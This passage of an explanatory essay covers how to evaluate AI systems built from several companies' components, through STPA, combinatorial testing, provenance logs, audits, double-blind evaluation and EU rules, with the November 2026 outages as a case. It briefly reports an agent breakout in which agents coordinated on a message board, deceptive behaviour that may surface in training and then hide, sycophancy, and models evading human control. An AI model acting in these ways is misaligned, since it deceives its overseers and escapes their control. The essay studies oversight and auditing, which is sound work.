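Even a small system can have a lot of scenarios for a small team to write and keep up to date. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios, because each action can be unsafe in four ways, each with four kinds of cause. The number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of control actions, at 16 for each, although they call such growth potentially exponential.

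Language models seem well suited to this repetitive part. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at working through the checklist of ways an action can go wrong. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite three earlier studies with less encouraging results. In two of them, about half of the output or less was correct, and in the third, the results were unreliable without human help.

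In their own tool, people define the losses, hazards and control structure. The tool then gives OpenAI's GPT-4o a picture of the control structure and prompts it for up to 50 unsafe actions or scenarios at once, which an engineer accepts or rejects. They report high accuracy, but they tested the tool on an example from the STPA handbook, which has been public since 2018, so the answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Counting the suggestions an engineer accepts also doesn't reveal dangers that the model missed.

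*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that addresses one kind of omission by creating an empty entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. For each entry, the model has to describe an unsafe action or explain why none applies. The tool also checks the result for common errors, such as vague requirements ("the system should be safe") and references to safety standards that do not exist.

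The choice of model still matters. Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 safety principles appeared in the results. A strong pair of models recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15. No model can fill in an entry for a control action missing from the diagram. If nobody knew that the chatbot's server filed reports, the tool could complete every entry and still miss the hazard. Automation therefore saves the most work in the last two steps, while the first two depend on what the company knows about its system.

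### Covering every pair with nine tests

STPA can suggest that old messages and a low crisis threshold might be a bad combination, but only a test can show whether they are. Suppose the company is considering three settings for each of four components:

- **Database:** supplies no earlier messages, one week of them or three months
- **AI service:** has a low, medium or high crisis threshold (a low one flags more people)
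- **Crisis plan:** gives self-help advice, gives a counsellor's number or offers a call
- **Report rule:** files reports automatically, with the officer's approval or with the employee's agreement

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible combinations. But the nine tests below cover every pair of settings.

| Test | Earlier messages | Threshold | Crisis plan | Report rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Low | Advice | Automatic |
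| 2 | None | Medium | Number | Employee agrees |
| 3 | None | High | Call | Officer approves |
| 4 | One week | Low | Number | Officer approves |
| 5 | One week | Medium | Call | Automatic |
| 6 | One week | High | Advice | Employee agrees |
| 7 | Three months | Low | Call | Employee agrees |
| 8 | Three months | Medium | Advice | Officer approves |
| 9 | Three months | High | Number | Automatic |

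In any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs of settings appears exactly once. For example, three months of messages and automatic reports appear together only in test 9. The four components can be paired in six ways, which gives 6 × 9 = 54 pairs of settings, and each test covers six of them. Covering every pair takes at least nine tests, because any two components have nine pairs of settings and each test can cover only one of these.

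The company should run each test with at least two simulated employees, one for each loss. The first is tired after a busy quarter but not in crisis, and the second is in crisis but plays it down. The testers know the right outcome for both because they wrote the characters.

Suppose the AI service overlooks the second employee only when it has no earlier messages and a high threshold. Test 3 contains this pair, so the testers would see the missed crisis. They wouldn't know which pair caused it, because test 3 contains five others. To find out, they would have to change one setting at a time and repeat the test. They also couldn't calculate an interaction effect from the nine results alone, because the other settings change from test to test.

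Language models' answers vary, so running each test once would not be enough. With 100 runs of each test for each employee, nine tests would require 1,800 conversations, compared with 16,200 for all 81 combinations.

### Choosing three-way tests

Now suppose the AI service wrongly flags the tired employee only when it has three months of messages and a low threshold. A needless report then requires a third setting, automatic filing. The nine tests include every pair from this combination:

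- Test 1 has the low threshold and automatic filing, but no earlier messages.
- Test 7 has three months of messages and the low threshold, but the employee has to agree, and she refuses.
- Test 9 has three months of messages and automatic filing, but the threshold is high.

The nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 three-way combinations of the four components' settings. None of the nine produces a needless report, so the company could pass them all and still launch a dangerous version.

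The 18 unsafe groups of three updates that Zhang and colleagues found in AI agents were effects of this kind. For the chatbot, 27 well-chosen tests would cover every three-way combination, which may be feasible. Covering every combination soon becomes impractical in a larger system. Zhang and colleagues' formula for agents with three kinds of updatable component gives 1,300 combinations of versions from at least two kinds when an agent has ten versions of each. One new version adds another 120.

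STPA can help choose which of these to test. The analysis of the chatbot already includes a server that reports somebody who is not in crisis, and a scenario in which old messages mislead the AI service. Together they suggest a tenth test with three months of messages, a low threshold and automatic filing. This test requires 200 more conversations, far fewer than testing every combination would.

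The STPA can also suggest settings that the original plan left out. None of the nine tests includes an AI service that answers too late, because the testers listed only thresholds. Once the scenario is written down, they can add "no answer" as a fourth setting for the service. Test results can also improve the STPA. If a test fails in a way that no scenario predicted, the control structure is probably missing a connection.

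A small set of tests is more useful when testers record what happens at each step in the chain. A tester who checks only for reports would mark test 7 as passed, but one who also records the AI service's result would see that it wrongly flagged the tired employee. She could then work out what automatic filing would do without testing all three settings together.

### What both methods miss

Neither method can address a loss that nobody has identified. If the company does not consider needless reports harmful, analysts using STPA will not look for their causes, and testers may count every report as a success. OpenAI's launch tests had a similar gap before the sycophancy update.

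Unknown components cause a similar problem. If the vendor quietly uses another company's model, that model will be missing from both the control structure and the list of settings. A supplier can also change a component after the tests, and the company can repeat the analysis in response only if someone tells it about the change.

A language model's behaviour is also difficult to divide into settings. A system prompt has no natural "low", "medium" and "high", and two prompts that look equivalent may have different effects. Success with three prompts is therefore little evidence of success with a fourth. STPA doesn't solve this either. Rismani and Shelby's team found it hard to break an image generator's internal structure into components or draw it as a control structure, so they analysed the processes around the model instead.

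Agents that choose their components while running are even harder to test. Neumann and Singh give the example of an agent that searches for services suited to its task and picks one. If the chatbot were such an agent, it might find an online symptom checker and send it the employee's messages. Testers could not have included that service in a table of settings, because nobody had chosen it yet.

Analysts can still examine the agent's choice of service. In STPA, "the agent connects to a new service" is a control action, and it is unsafe if the service may pass on health information. The company could allow only approved services, which would make the list finite and testable again but remove much of the benefit of letting the agent choose.

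Combinations can also be checked during use. Zhang and colleagues' monitor checks only interactions that are active in the current run, and it had to check between 20.1% and 33.6% of the actions agents proposed. But it relies partly on a language model to predict which combinations might be dangerous, and it can stop an action only if it has recognised the combination behind that action.

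## Tracing behaviour across organisations, and the access it requires

When tests miss a dangerous combination, someone has to work out afterwards what each component did. Neumann and Singh point to three ideas that could help: decision provenance, reviewability and traceability. Singh helped develop two of them, so this is not an independent recommendation. All three predate ChatGPT and were designed to hold organisations to account for automated decisions. They depend on companies keeping useful records and letting other people see them.

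### Provenance, reviewability and traceability

Data provenance is a record of where data came from and what happened to it, which scientists use to make their results reproducible. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed keeping similar records for automated decisions. These would track data through every system that contributed to a decision, and then track the decision's effects into other systems, much as manufacturers track parts through a supply chain. In one of their examples, a faulty sensor causes disruption elsewhere, and people may not connect the two without a record of what passed between the systems.

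Programmers can build the recording into an application, but it captures only what they thought to include. The platform that the application runs on can also record all the data passing between programs. This misses less, but the records can become huge and hard to interpret, and they don't cover anything outside the platform. Neither method can capture why an employee ignored a warning unless she writes it down. Singh and colleagues therefore expect companies to need a mixture of automatic and manual records.

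Reviewability covers more of what people do. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) borrowed the idea from English administrative law, where a court reviewing an official's decision mostly asks whether the process was lawful. Without having to reconstruct the official's thoughts, the court can check whether she relied on irrelevant information. Similarly, a reviewer could check which data a company chose for a model without understanding how the model works.

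Cobbe and colleagues' framework has twelve steps in four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. For the workplace mental health chatbot, the records would begin with the employer's reasons for buying it and continue to what happened to the employees the chatbot reported. Under the framework, a system with several models needs records of each one and some consideration of how the models interact in use.

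They want companies to keep records that are accurate, comprehensible, relevant to the people who will review them, and no more detailed than necessary. Too much information can hide a problem, but an incomplete record can make the problem appear to lie in the wrong place.

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll asks for an account of how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. He derived requirements for software from AI principles and policy documents from around the world, and found gaps between those requirements and the available tools.

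Engineers often use "traceability" more narrowly. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, quotes an international standard that defines it as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items such as a requirement and a test. Companies approximate this with ticket and build numbers. These can link a change to the version that contained it, but they cannot show whether anyone had a good reason for the change.

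Provenance is the most directly useful of these ideas for tracing component cascades because it follows data from one component to the next. Tracing the stakeholder cascade also requires the records that Cobbe and Kroll describe, because it depends on knowing who chose each component and what they expected it to do.

### What companies record in practice

In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 professionals who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and nearly half also kept some records by hand. But 39% said other businesses helped operate the system, and a company's own log may not cover what those businesses did.

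There is much less evidence that anyone can use such records to follow a decision across a whole chain. W3C PROV, a common format, can describe which party did what to a piece of data. However, *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation system, points out that earlier research defines what should be traceable but does not map where provenance breaks down in a large platform's working recommender.

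Engineers describe problems with traceability in interviews. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) covers the software that lets cars recognise their surroundings, and 7 of its 19 interviewees raised the issue. One said it was hard to find which module was at fault, and that a module might work properly but behave strangely in combination with something else. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a practitioner called the lack of traceability a "significant issue" at his organisation, where people copied AI-generated content into their work without recording its origin.

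Agents need more detailed logs because they choose their own steps. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a paper about an open-source agent, argues that an agent's records should include what it read from memory, which files and tools it used, and its intermediate decisions. These records could reveal a component no tester had listed, such as an online symptom checker the mental health chatbot had found by itself.

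### A log for one request

Suppose a customer asks the furniture retailer's chatbot whether she can return a sofa that she bought in a sale. The retailer refunds sale items only if they arrive damaged, and her sofa is fine. The chatbot replies, "Yes, we can refund your sofa." A simplified log of the request might look like this:

| Component | Version | Input | Change made | Responsible organisation |
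|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3.2 | The question | Added a note about her earlier refund for a damaged sale lamp | Software firm that built the chatbot |
| Search software | 7.0 | The question and the note | Added the policy's paragraph on damaged sale items | Search vendor |
| Model | October release | The question, note, paragraph and system prompt | Wrote "Yes, we can refund your sofa. It must have arrived damaged." | Model developer |
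| Guardrail | 1.4 | The full reply | None | Model developer |
| Template | 12 | The full reply | Deleted the second sentence | Retailer |

Each column answers a different question:

- **Component:** What took part, and in what order?
- **Version:** Is this the version that somebody tested?
- **Input:** What information did the component have? The guardrail, for example, received a reply that still included the condition, so it had little reason to block it.
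- **Change made:** Where did the meaning change?
- **Responsible organisation:** Who can explain or repair this step?

A real log would also need times, a request number, and the versions of the system prompt and the returns policy. The Australian government's *Statement 4* on AI auditing calls for a record of who changed the system, under what authority and why. In this case, that record could show whether the person who shortened the template knew that doing so might delete conditions.

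From the log, the template appears to be at fault, since it deleted the crucial sentence. The retailer could test whether anything else contributed by replaying the request many times with one component changed. The table gives invented results.

| Replay | False promises in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 90 |
| No memory note | 2 |
| No cut by the template | 3 |
| Neither the note nor the cut | 1 |

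Without the note, the search software finds the general rule that sale items are not refundable, and the model answers no. The customer sees the condition if the answer is not cut. The interaction effect is 90 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 86 percentage points, so nearly all of the failure depends on the note and the cut together. Either the software firm or the retailer could prevent this mistake. Changing the template is probably better, because the template could also delete conditions from other answers, but the replay alone cannot establish that.

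The first row is a check on the log. If replaying the unchanged request had produced only 5 false promises, the original reply might have been a fluke, or the log might be missing something that influenced that reply.

If the software firm refused to share its part of the log, the search software would seem to have picked a paragraph about damaged goods for no reason, and the retailer might blame the search vendor. Cobbe and colleagues warn about this kind of misleading record.

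Replaying a request also requires more than its log. *From Observability to Significance in Distributed Information Systems* (2019) illustrates the difference with a river, which an observer can trace to its source but cannot make flow back. The retailer could read October's log the following spring, but it could not replay the request if the developer had withdrawn the October model. With an agent, a careless replay could send a second email or pay a second refund, so the tester would have to simulate the outside world. Anthropic could rerun its security incidents because it had both the records and the models.

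### Why companies may not keep or share the log

A supplier may regard its part of the log as a trade secret. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies and was refused the information because the system was a third party's protected intellectual property. They recommend that buyers arrange in advance to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. The sofa log would require fairly little disclosure, since the search vendor would only have to share which paragraph its software selected, not how. Replays require more access, because somebody has to provide a working copy of each component or run it on request.

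Logs also contain personal data. To trace the mental health report, the employer and its vendor might have to keep copies of the employee's late-night messages, which would give more people a chance to read or misuse them. Deleting the copies quickly would protect her privacy but could destroy the evidence she needs to challenge the report.

For reasons like these, Singh and colleagues expect provenance records to remain spread across organisations, with controls on who can search them. Each company could keep its own records under a shared request number and release them only for an investigation. That would limit exposure, but every company would have to use compatible records and keep them long enough.

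Security is also a reason for secrecy. Neumann and Singh warn that publishing a system prompt that contains safety rules could help attackers design a jailbreak. They suggest disclosing such information selectively, which would let an auditor read the prompt while keeping it from the public.

A company may also be reluctant to keep evidence that could be used against it. Singh and colleagues note that companies can also have a reason to keep good records, which may prove that they did nothing wrong. Secure logging can make later tampering easier to detect, but it cannot recover an event that the company never recorded.

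Keeping a log can change the behaviour it is meant to record. Chappidi and colleagues call this "accountability capture", in which organisations rearrange their work to make it recordable and people adapt to the recording. In their survey, 58 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. For example, some employees became more careful with customers' details.

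But 23 of the 100 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people changing large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changing it back after the audit. An auditor who relied on those records would have misjudged the organisation's performance.

The same could happen with the wellbeing officer who handles the chatbot's reports. If her manager used the log to measure how quickly she closed cases, she might close some after a single reassuring message. The log would then show an efficient process, even though an employee in crisis could have been left without help. Chappidi and colleagues recruited their respondents online, and most had no more than five years' experience, so the survey is better evidence that such evasion happens than of how common it is.

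### Auditing a company as well as its products

Outside auditors could examine records that a company will not publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose this for the developers of the most capable models. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information such as model internals, training processes, records of safety decisions and interviews with staff. They would check each company's claims and compare its practices with regulations and industry standards.

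The proposal covers the whole company to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor tests one component and treats the result as sufficient to judge the system or the company. Neumann and Singh make a similar complaint about testing models in isolation. Brundage and colleagues add that a model can cause harm before its developer releases it, as the security tests involving Irregular later showed.

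They define four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit provides. Level 1 reflects the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at its risks. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

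An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. If the retailer had approved its chatbot on the assumption that it used the October model, a new release would suspend the approval until someone rechecked the combination.

Even a thorough audit of one company can miss a problem that the company shares with others. The four developers that used Irregular shared such a problem, and auditors who worked for several of them, or for Irregular, would have had a better chance of noticing it.

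In May 2026, more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research. They agreed that audits of system safety and organisational safety are not common in AI, and that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents. This suggests that companies need stronger reasons to use the methods they already have.

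The terms of access can determine what an audit finds. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes METR's investigation of the breakout that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training, so they could not trace its cause further back.

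Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants outsiders to examine training as well. It argues that a troubling behaviour can appear partway through training and then disappear from view before the model is finished. It proposes three levels of access: intermediate versions of the model, training data and records, and the developer's decisions about warning signs. Apollo intends to do these assessments itself, so it would benefit if developers adopted the idea.

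### Testing a model without seeing it

An outside evaluator usually has to send its test questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read and later train on them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but developers almost never hand over the weights of a proprietary frontier model. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" evaluation meant to protect both sides.

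OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an organisation that develops benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used questions of its own. MINT Research gives the details of AVERI's test:

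1. Google and AVERI agreed on the code that would run and on who would receive the results.
2. Either side could hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts could call only approved functions that had no connection to the network.
3. The code ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware supplied evidence of which code was running.
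4. Encrypted questions and model weights entered the enclave.
5. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, and then gave Google a confidential report.

The pilot fell short of this design in some respects. Some of Google's proprietary code was too difficult to replace with open-source code, so AVERI could not inspect all of it and accepted the risk. Google's own services also signed and verified the evidence about what was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The extra computing cost was under 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

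Google and its partners did not publish a score for the model, so the pilot provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety. The pilot tested a model on a set of questions, which Neumann and Singh consider insufficient by itself. It did not examine a company's system prompt, search software or review staff.

The technique could still be useful for cascades. The retailer's search vendor and model developer could put their components into one enclave and let an evaluator test the combination without either company showing the other its code. But the pilot needed a lot of coordination even for a small model that fitted on a single graphics chip, and a chain with more companies would need more code reviews and agreements.

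### What current rules require along the chain

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the chain. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations and, where applicable, how they interact with external hardware and software. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. For models released before the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

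Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The open-weight model in the mental health chatbot might therefore come without this information. The duty also applies in only one direction, so the furniture retailer does not have to tell the model's developer about its template or returns policy.

The rules are stricter for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that supply components for such a system will have to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give its provider, the company legally responsible for it. High-risk systems will have to log events automatically, and providers and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

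EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The retailer's chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, but the mental health chatbot might if the employer used its reports to monitor staff or decide on promotions.

Six months may be too short a minimum for keeping logs. Anthropic did not discover its January security incident until August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence of a failure that took as long to discover.

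The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Of all these rules, this comes closest to requiring an evaluation of cascades. But the duty falls on a single provider, which may not be able to see what happens inside the other systems. The required analysis of interactions also covers only other AI systems, whereas the sofa refund went wrong partly because of a template, which is ordinary software.

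Other rules focus on the developers of advanced models. According to MINT Research, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries.

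The AI companies that joined the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 promised to bring in outside auditors, who could check how a developer oversees its suppliers. Such checks would have been relevant to the Irregular incidents. But the promises cover only those companies, not the retailer, its search vendor or the firm that built its chatbot.

None of these rules or commitments makes anyone responsible for testing how several companies' components behave together. The retailer would have to negotiate its own contracts, often with much larger suppliers, to get the necessary logs, notice of updates and permission to replay requests.

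## Where an evaluation should stop

An evaluator with access to every company's records would still have to decide how far to follow the chain. The furniture retailer's chatbot depends on a model, the model on its training data, and the data on millions of people who wrote web pages. In the other direction, a wrongly promised refund can lead to a dispute with the customer's bank. Evaluators who try to follow every effect will never finish, but critics can call any stopping point arbitrary.

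Neumann and Singh give no rule for where an evaluation should stop. They say that what counts as a component depends on how closely an auditor looks, and that an audit should suit each party's access, objectives and responsibilities. Extending their soup metaphor, they note that a diner cares about the dish, a chef about technique and an inspector about food safety. This explains why audits can have different limits, but limited access is a poor reason to set one, because a company could then shrink its own evaluation by refusing to share records.

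It can also be unclear what counts as a single product in a test. Brundage, in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, notes that OpenAI's o3 model scored differently on tests depending on how much computing power it used. OpenAI could also give Deep Research, an agent built on o3, far more computing power, and he thinks any decision about whether that was still the same system would be arbitrary. He would put more effort into evaluating companies, because they have a legal identity and an address.

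Evaluators already work without a natural boundary, but they need a reason for stopping where they do. The outages of November 2026 show how hard it can be to justify a stopping point.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November, failures disrupted email, flights, banks and a classified US intelligence network. AI tools had been finding large numbers of software flaws, and organisations were hurrying to install patches to fix them. Some of the patches reportedly caused failures. If so, a cascade that began with an AI model finding flaws left bank customers unable to reach their money.

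The evidence for that differs greatly between outages.

| Outage | Cause given by the organisation | Who blamed patches for this outage |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email | Two software bugs, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity | – |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment | – |
| United Airlines | A technology problem | – |
| Apple | A technical issue | – |
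| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug | A senator's office and unnamed sources, speaking of banks in general |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Reduced performance during scheduled maintenance | The director of national intelligence |

The two largest disruptions have the weakest link to patching. According to Deutscher (2026), *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, Microsoft's email service was down for nearly a day, affecting 450 million users, and one of the two bugs had gone undetected for three months. The FAA's problem involved a router in Arkansas and led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights.

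The NSA case has the strongest link. *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the disruption on patches meant to fix a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes his explanation that some systems did not come back up after staff patched them. The disruption lasted three days. But the NSA itself did not name PHP as the cause, according to *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (EconoTimes, 2026).

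The bank outages fall in between. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a newspaper report in which three unnamed people said that bank executives had blamed hurried patches in private talks with Congress. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked the outages to patches. Chase's explanation could be compatible with this if a patch introduced the bug, but the bank has not said so.

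Clayton also claimed more broadly that the week's disruptions happened because companies were patching on a much larger scale than before. The next day he told a House committee that the disruptions were separate outages associated with "maintenance and technical changes", a phrase that could include almost any work on a computer system.

The timing doesn't settle the matter either. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) cites figures from Downdetector, a website that collects outage reports. Americans filed nearly 6 million reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But the past 30 days had included only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

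### What the flaw-finding model contributed

Even for the NSA, the role of AI is uncertain. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describes the history of two critical flaws in PHP. Together with Clayton's account, it gives this possible chain:

1. In 2024 an outside security audit turned up signs of one of the flaws. PHP's maintainers worried that a fix would break other software, and work on it repeatedly stalled.
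2. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security firm, reported both flaws. The maintainers then made fixing them their top priority.
3. On 21 October PHP released the patches, a day earlier than planned because rumours had begun to spread.
4. In November some of the NSA's systems failed to restart after patching.

*AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the two flaws. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the NSA was installing the October patches. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw behind the NSA's work.

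If the chain is real, an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release could have tested the model's advice about repairs, though it could not have included the NSA's classified servers or a patch that did not exist yet. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that an AI tool may find a flaw in seconds without accounting for what else a fix will break, and that the person approving the patch sees only the recommendation. An evaluator could give the model old flaws whose fixes are known to have caused trouble and check whether it warns of the side effects.

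Better advice would probably not have prevented this outage, though. PHP's maintainers had hesitated for so long partly because they already feared that a fix would disrupt third-party extensions. The NSA needed to know how its own servers would behave.

It is less clear whether the evaluation should have considered the growing number of patches. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. This increase can cause trouble even if every patch is sound, because staff installing eight times as many have less time to test each one. Whose job it was to look into this depends on which of four possible limits is applied.

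### What the client controls

The simplest limit is to evaluate only what the client can change, which is practical because the client can act on any finding. For OpenAI, this includes the model, its filters and its terms of use for customers. For the NSA, it includes the order in which staff install patches and whether they first test them on a copy of the network.

It would also have worked well for the NSA outage. The agency didn't need to know who had discovered the flaw to test whether its servers would restart. But the test might have needed a realistic number of users, since a source told Matishak that logins put the most strain on the system.

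But a developer can affect an outcome without controlling every component involved. It doesn't control how a bank installs patches, but it decides who can use a powerful flaw-finding model and when. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had at first kept two such models from the public while software vendors used them to fix their products. The pace of those releases affected how many patches other organisations would have to install, so even an evaluation limited to what the developer controls should arguably consider the number of patches.

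Limiting an evaluation to what an organisation controls also encourages outsourcing. If the furniture retailer hired a contractor to run its guardrails, its evaluation would cover less, but the danger to customers would stay the same.

### What was foreseeable

A surge in patches was foreseeable about six months ahead. OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) records a warning in early May from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Computer Weekly quotes the centre's chief technology officer urging organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" across all types of software. In June, New Zealand's NCSC published *Frontier AI* (2026), which gives guidance on managing flaws discovered with the most advanced models.

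Whether an event was predictable depends on how specifically it is described. In May it was easy to predict that some organisations would install patches too quickly and break something, but it was not easy, at least for outsiders, to predict that the NSA's internal network would fail in the third week of November. With hindsight, almost any outage fits some earlier warning if the warning is vague enough.

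A fairer question is whether the prediction was specific enough for someone to choose a test. The warning in May was specific enough for a bank to rehearse installing ten times its usual number of patches in a month. It gave a model developer little idea which organisation's systems to examine, but a reason to ask software maintainers how many reports they could handle.

### How severe the loss would be

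Evaluators could instead follow the chain of effects as long as it leads to serious harm. They would then give disrupted flights and payments priority over a delayed newsletter. The NSA outage was disruptive, but Matishak's sources said the agency's classified national security work continued.

Leaving a flaw unpatched can also be disastrous, so the more dangerous the flaw, the stronger the case both for testing the patch carefully and for installing it at once. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that some disruption is a necessary phase, and compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is much better than letting it collapse.

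Severity alone is also a poor guide to where an evaluation should stop, because a chain of effects followed far enough will usually reach something terrible. A delayed email might, in principle, contribute to a patient's death. The evaluator needs some idea of how likely each step is before deciding which steps to examine.

### What another test would add

The last limit compares the benefit of one more test with its cost. Let p be the chance that a patch will break the system, d the chance that the test will reveal this in time, and L the loss if it breaks. Let c be the price of the test, t the number of days it takes, and h the expected loss from each day that the flaw stays open. The test is worth running if

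p × d × L > c + h × t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's patch has a 2% chance of stopping payments, which would cost $5 million. A trial on a copy of the system would catch 80% of such problems, so its expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.8 × $5 million, or $80,000. The trial costs $10,000, and each day of delay carries a 0.1% risk of a $50 million break-in, an expected loss of $50,000. A one-day trial is worthwhile because it costs $60,000 including the delay, but a two-day trial would cost $110,000, which is more than the expected benefit.

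After a successful first trial, a second of the same kind adds much less because it can find only problems the first missed. Even if it also finds 80% of those, its benefit is about $16,000. The bank should then install the patch, though it could still start with a few machines.

This gives evaluators a reason to stop that doesn't depend on the boundaries between companies. But p is hardest to estimate for combinations nobody has thought of, which are the ones that most need investigating. The result also depends on whose losses count. A model developer that ignored the bank's $5 million loss would see no benefit in a test that the bank's customers would pay for.

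### Where the limits disagree

The table applies the four limits to an evaluation for the developer of a flaw-finding model.

| Question for the evaluation | Control | Foreseeability | Severity | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model find and exploit serious flaws? | Include | Include | Include | Include for each new model |
| Will maintainers and users get more patches than they can test? | Include only the effects of the developer's release plans | Include | Include | Include while those plans can still change |
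| Will the NSA's servers restart after a PHP patch? | Leave out | Leave out | Possibly include | Leave out, since the NSA can test this better |

There is agreement about the model's abilities and mostly about the NSA's servers, but the number of patches is disputed. A developer could reasonably argue that it doesn't run other organisations' IT departments, and those organisations could reply that the developer knew how its model would affect their workload.

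The limits are easier to reconcile if each is used for a different decision. Foreseeability and severity are good reasons for somebody to run a test. Control helps determine who should run it, and the value of another test determines when to stop. A party that foresees a danger but cannot test for it should at least warn those who can. On this view, the developer should estimate how many flaws its model will uncover and share the figure with maintainers, while banks and agencies test their own systems under that load. STPA, which starts from losses and identifies who controls what, would lead to a similar division of work.

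Some dangers are still not clearly anyone's responsibility. PHP's release plan depended on several companies keeping the patch secret until users could install it. Calif accidentally published a video of an attack, and the PHP Foundation accuses another firm, Chainguard, of distributing the fix early. Each company could test its own software, but testing the timetable would have required a joint rehearsal, which somebody would have had to organise.

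### The case for keeping model tests central

The difficulty of deciding where an evaluation should stop is a good argument for testing models on their own, which avoids much of the problem. An evaluator can run the same tasks on ten models and compare the scores. The cost is also spread across every company that builds on the model. With 10,000 such companies, a $1 million test works out to $100 each, while a $20,000 evaluation of every company's own chain of components would cost $200 million in total.

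Another reason to test the model itself is that a developer has to decide whether to release it before knowing what most customers will build with it. For example, a developer can keep a model that finds software flaws from the public while vendors repair their software, but only if someone has already noticed how good the model is at finding them.

Some abilities are dangerous whatever system the model becomes part of. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system where people use it, with work on frontier AI, which often addresses questions that don't depend on one application. The paper's examples of such questions are whether a model can evade human control and whether it will explain how to make a bomb.

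Openly released weights make this argument much stronger. Brundage notes that users can undo a model's safeguards once its weights are public, and the developer cannot take the copies back. A thorough evaluation of the furniture retailer's chatbot does not show what a criminal could do by downloading the same model and running it without filters. Evaluators should therefore consider the most dangerous chain somebody could build, and test the model with good tools and no guardrails.

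Evaluators can safely ignore only the components that an attacker would remove. They still have to consider what people could add, because a model that fails a hacking task with poor tools may succeed with better ones.

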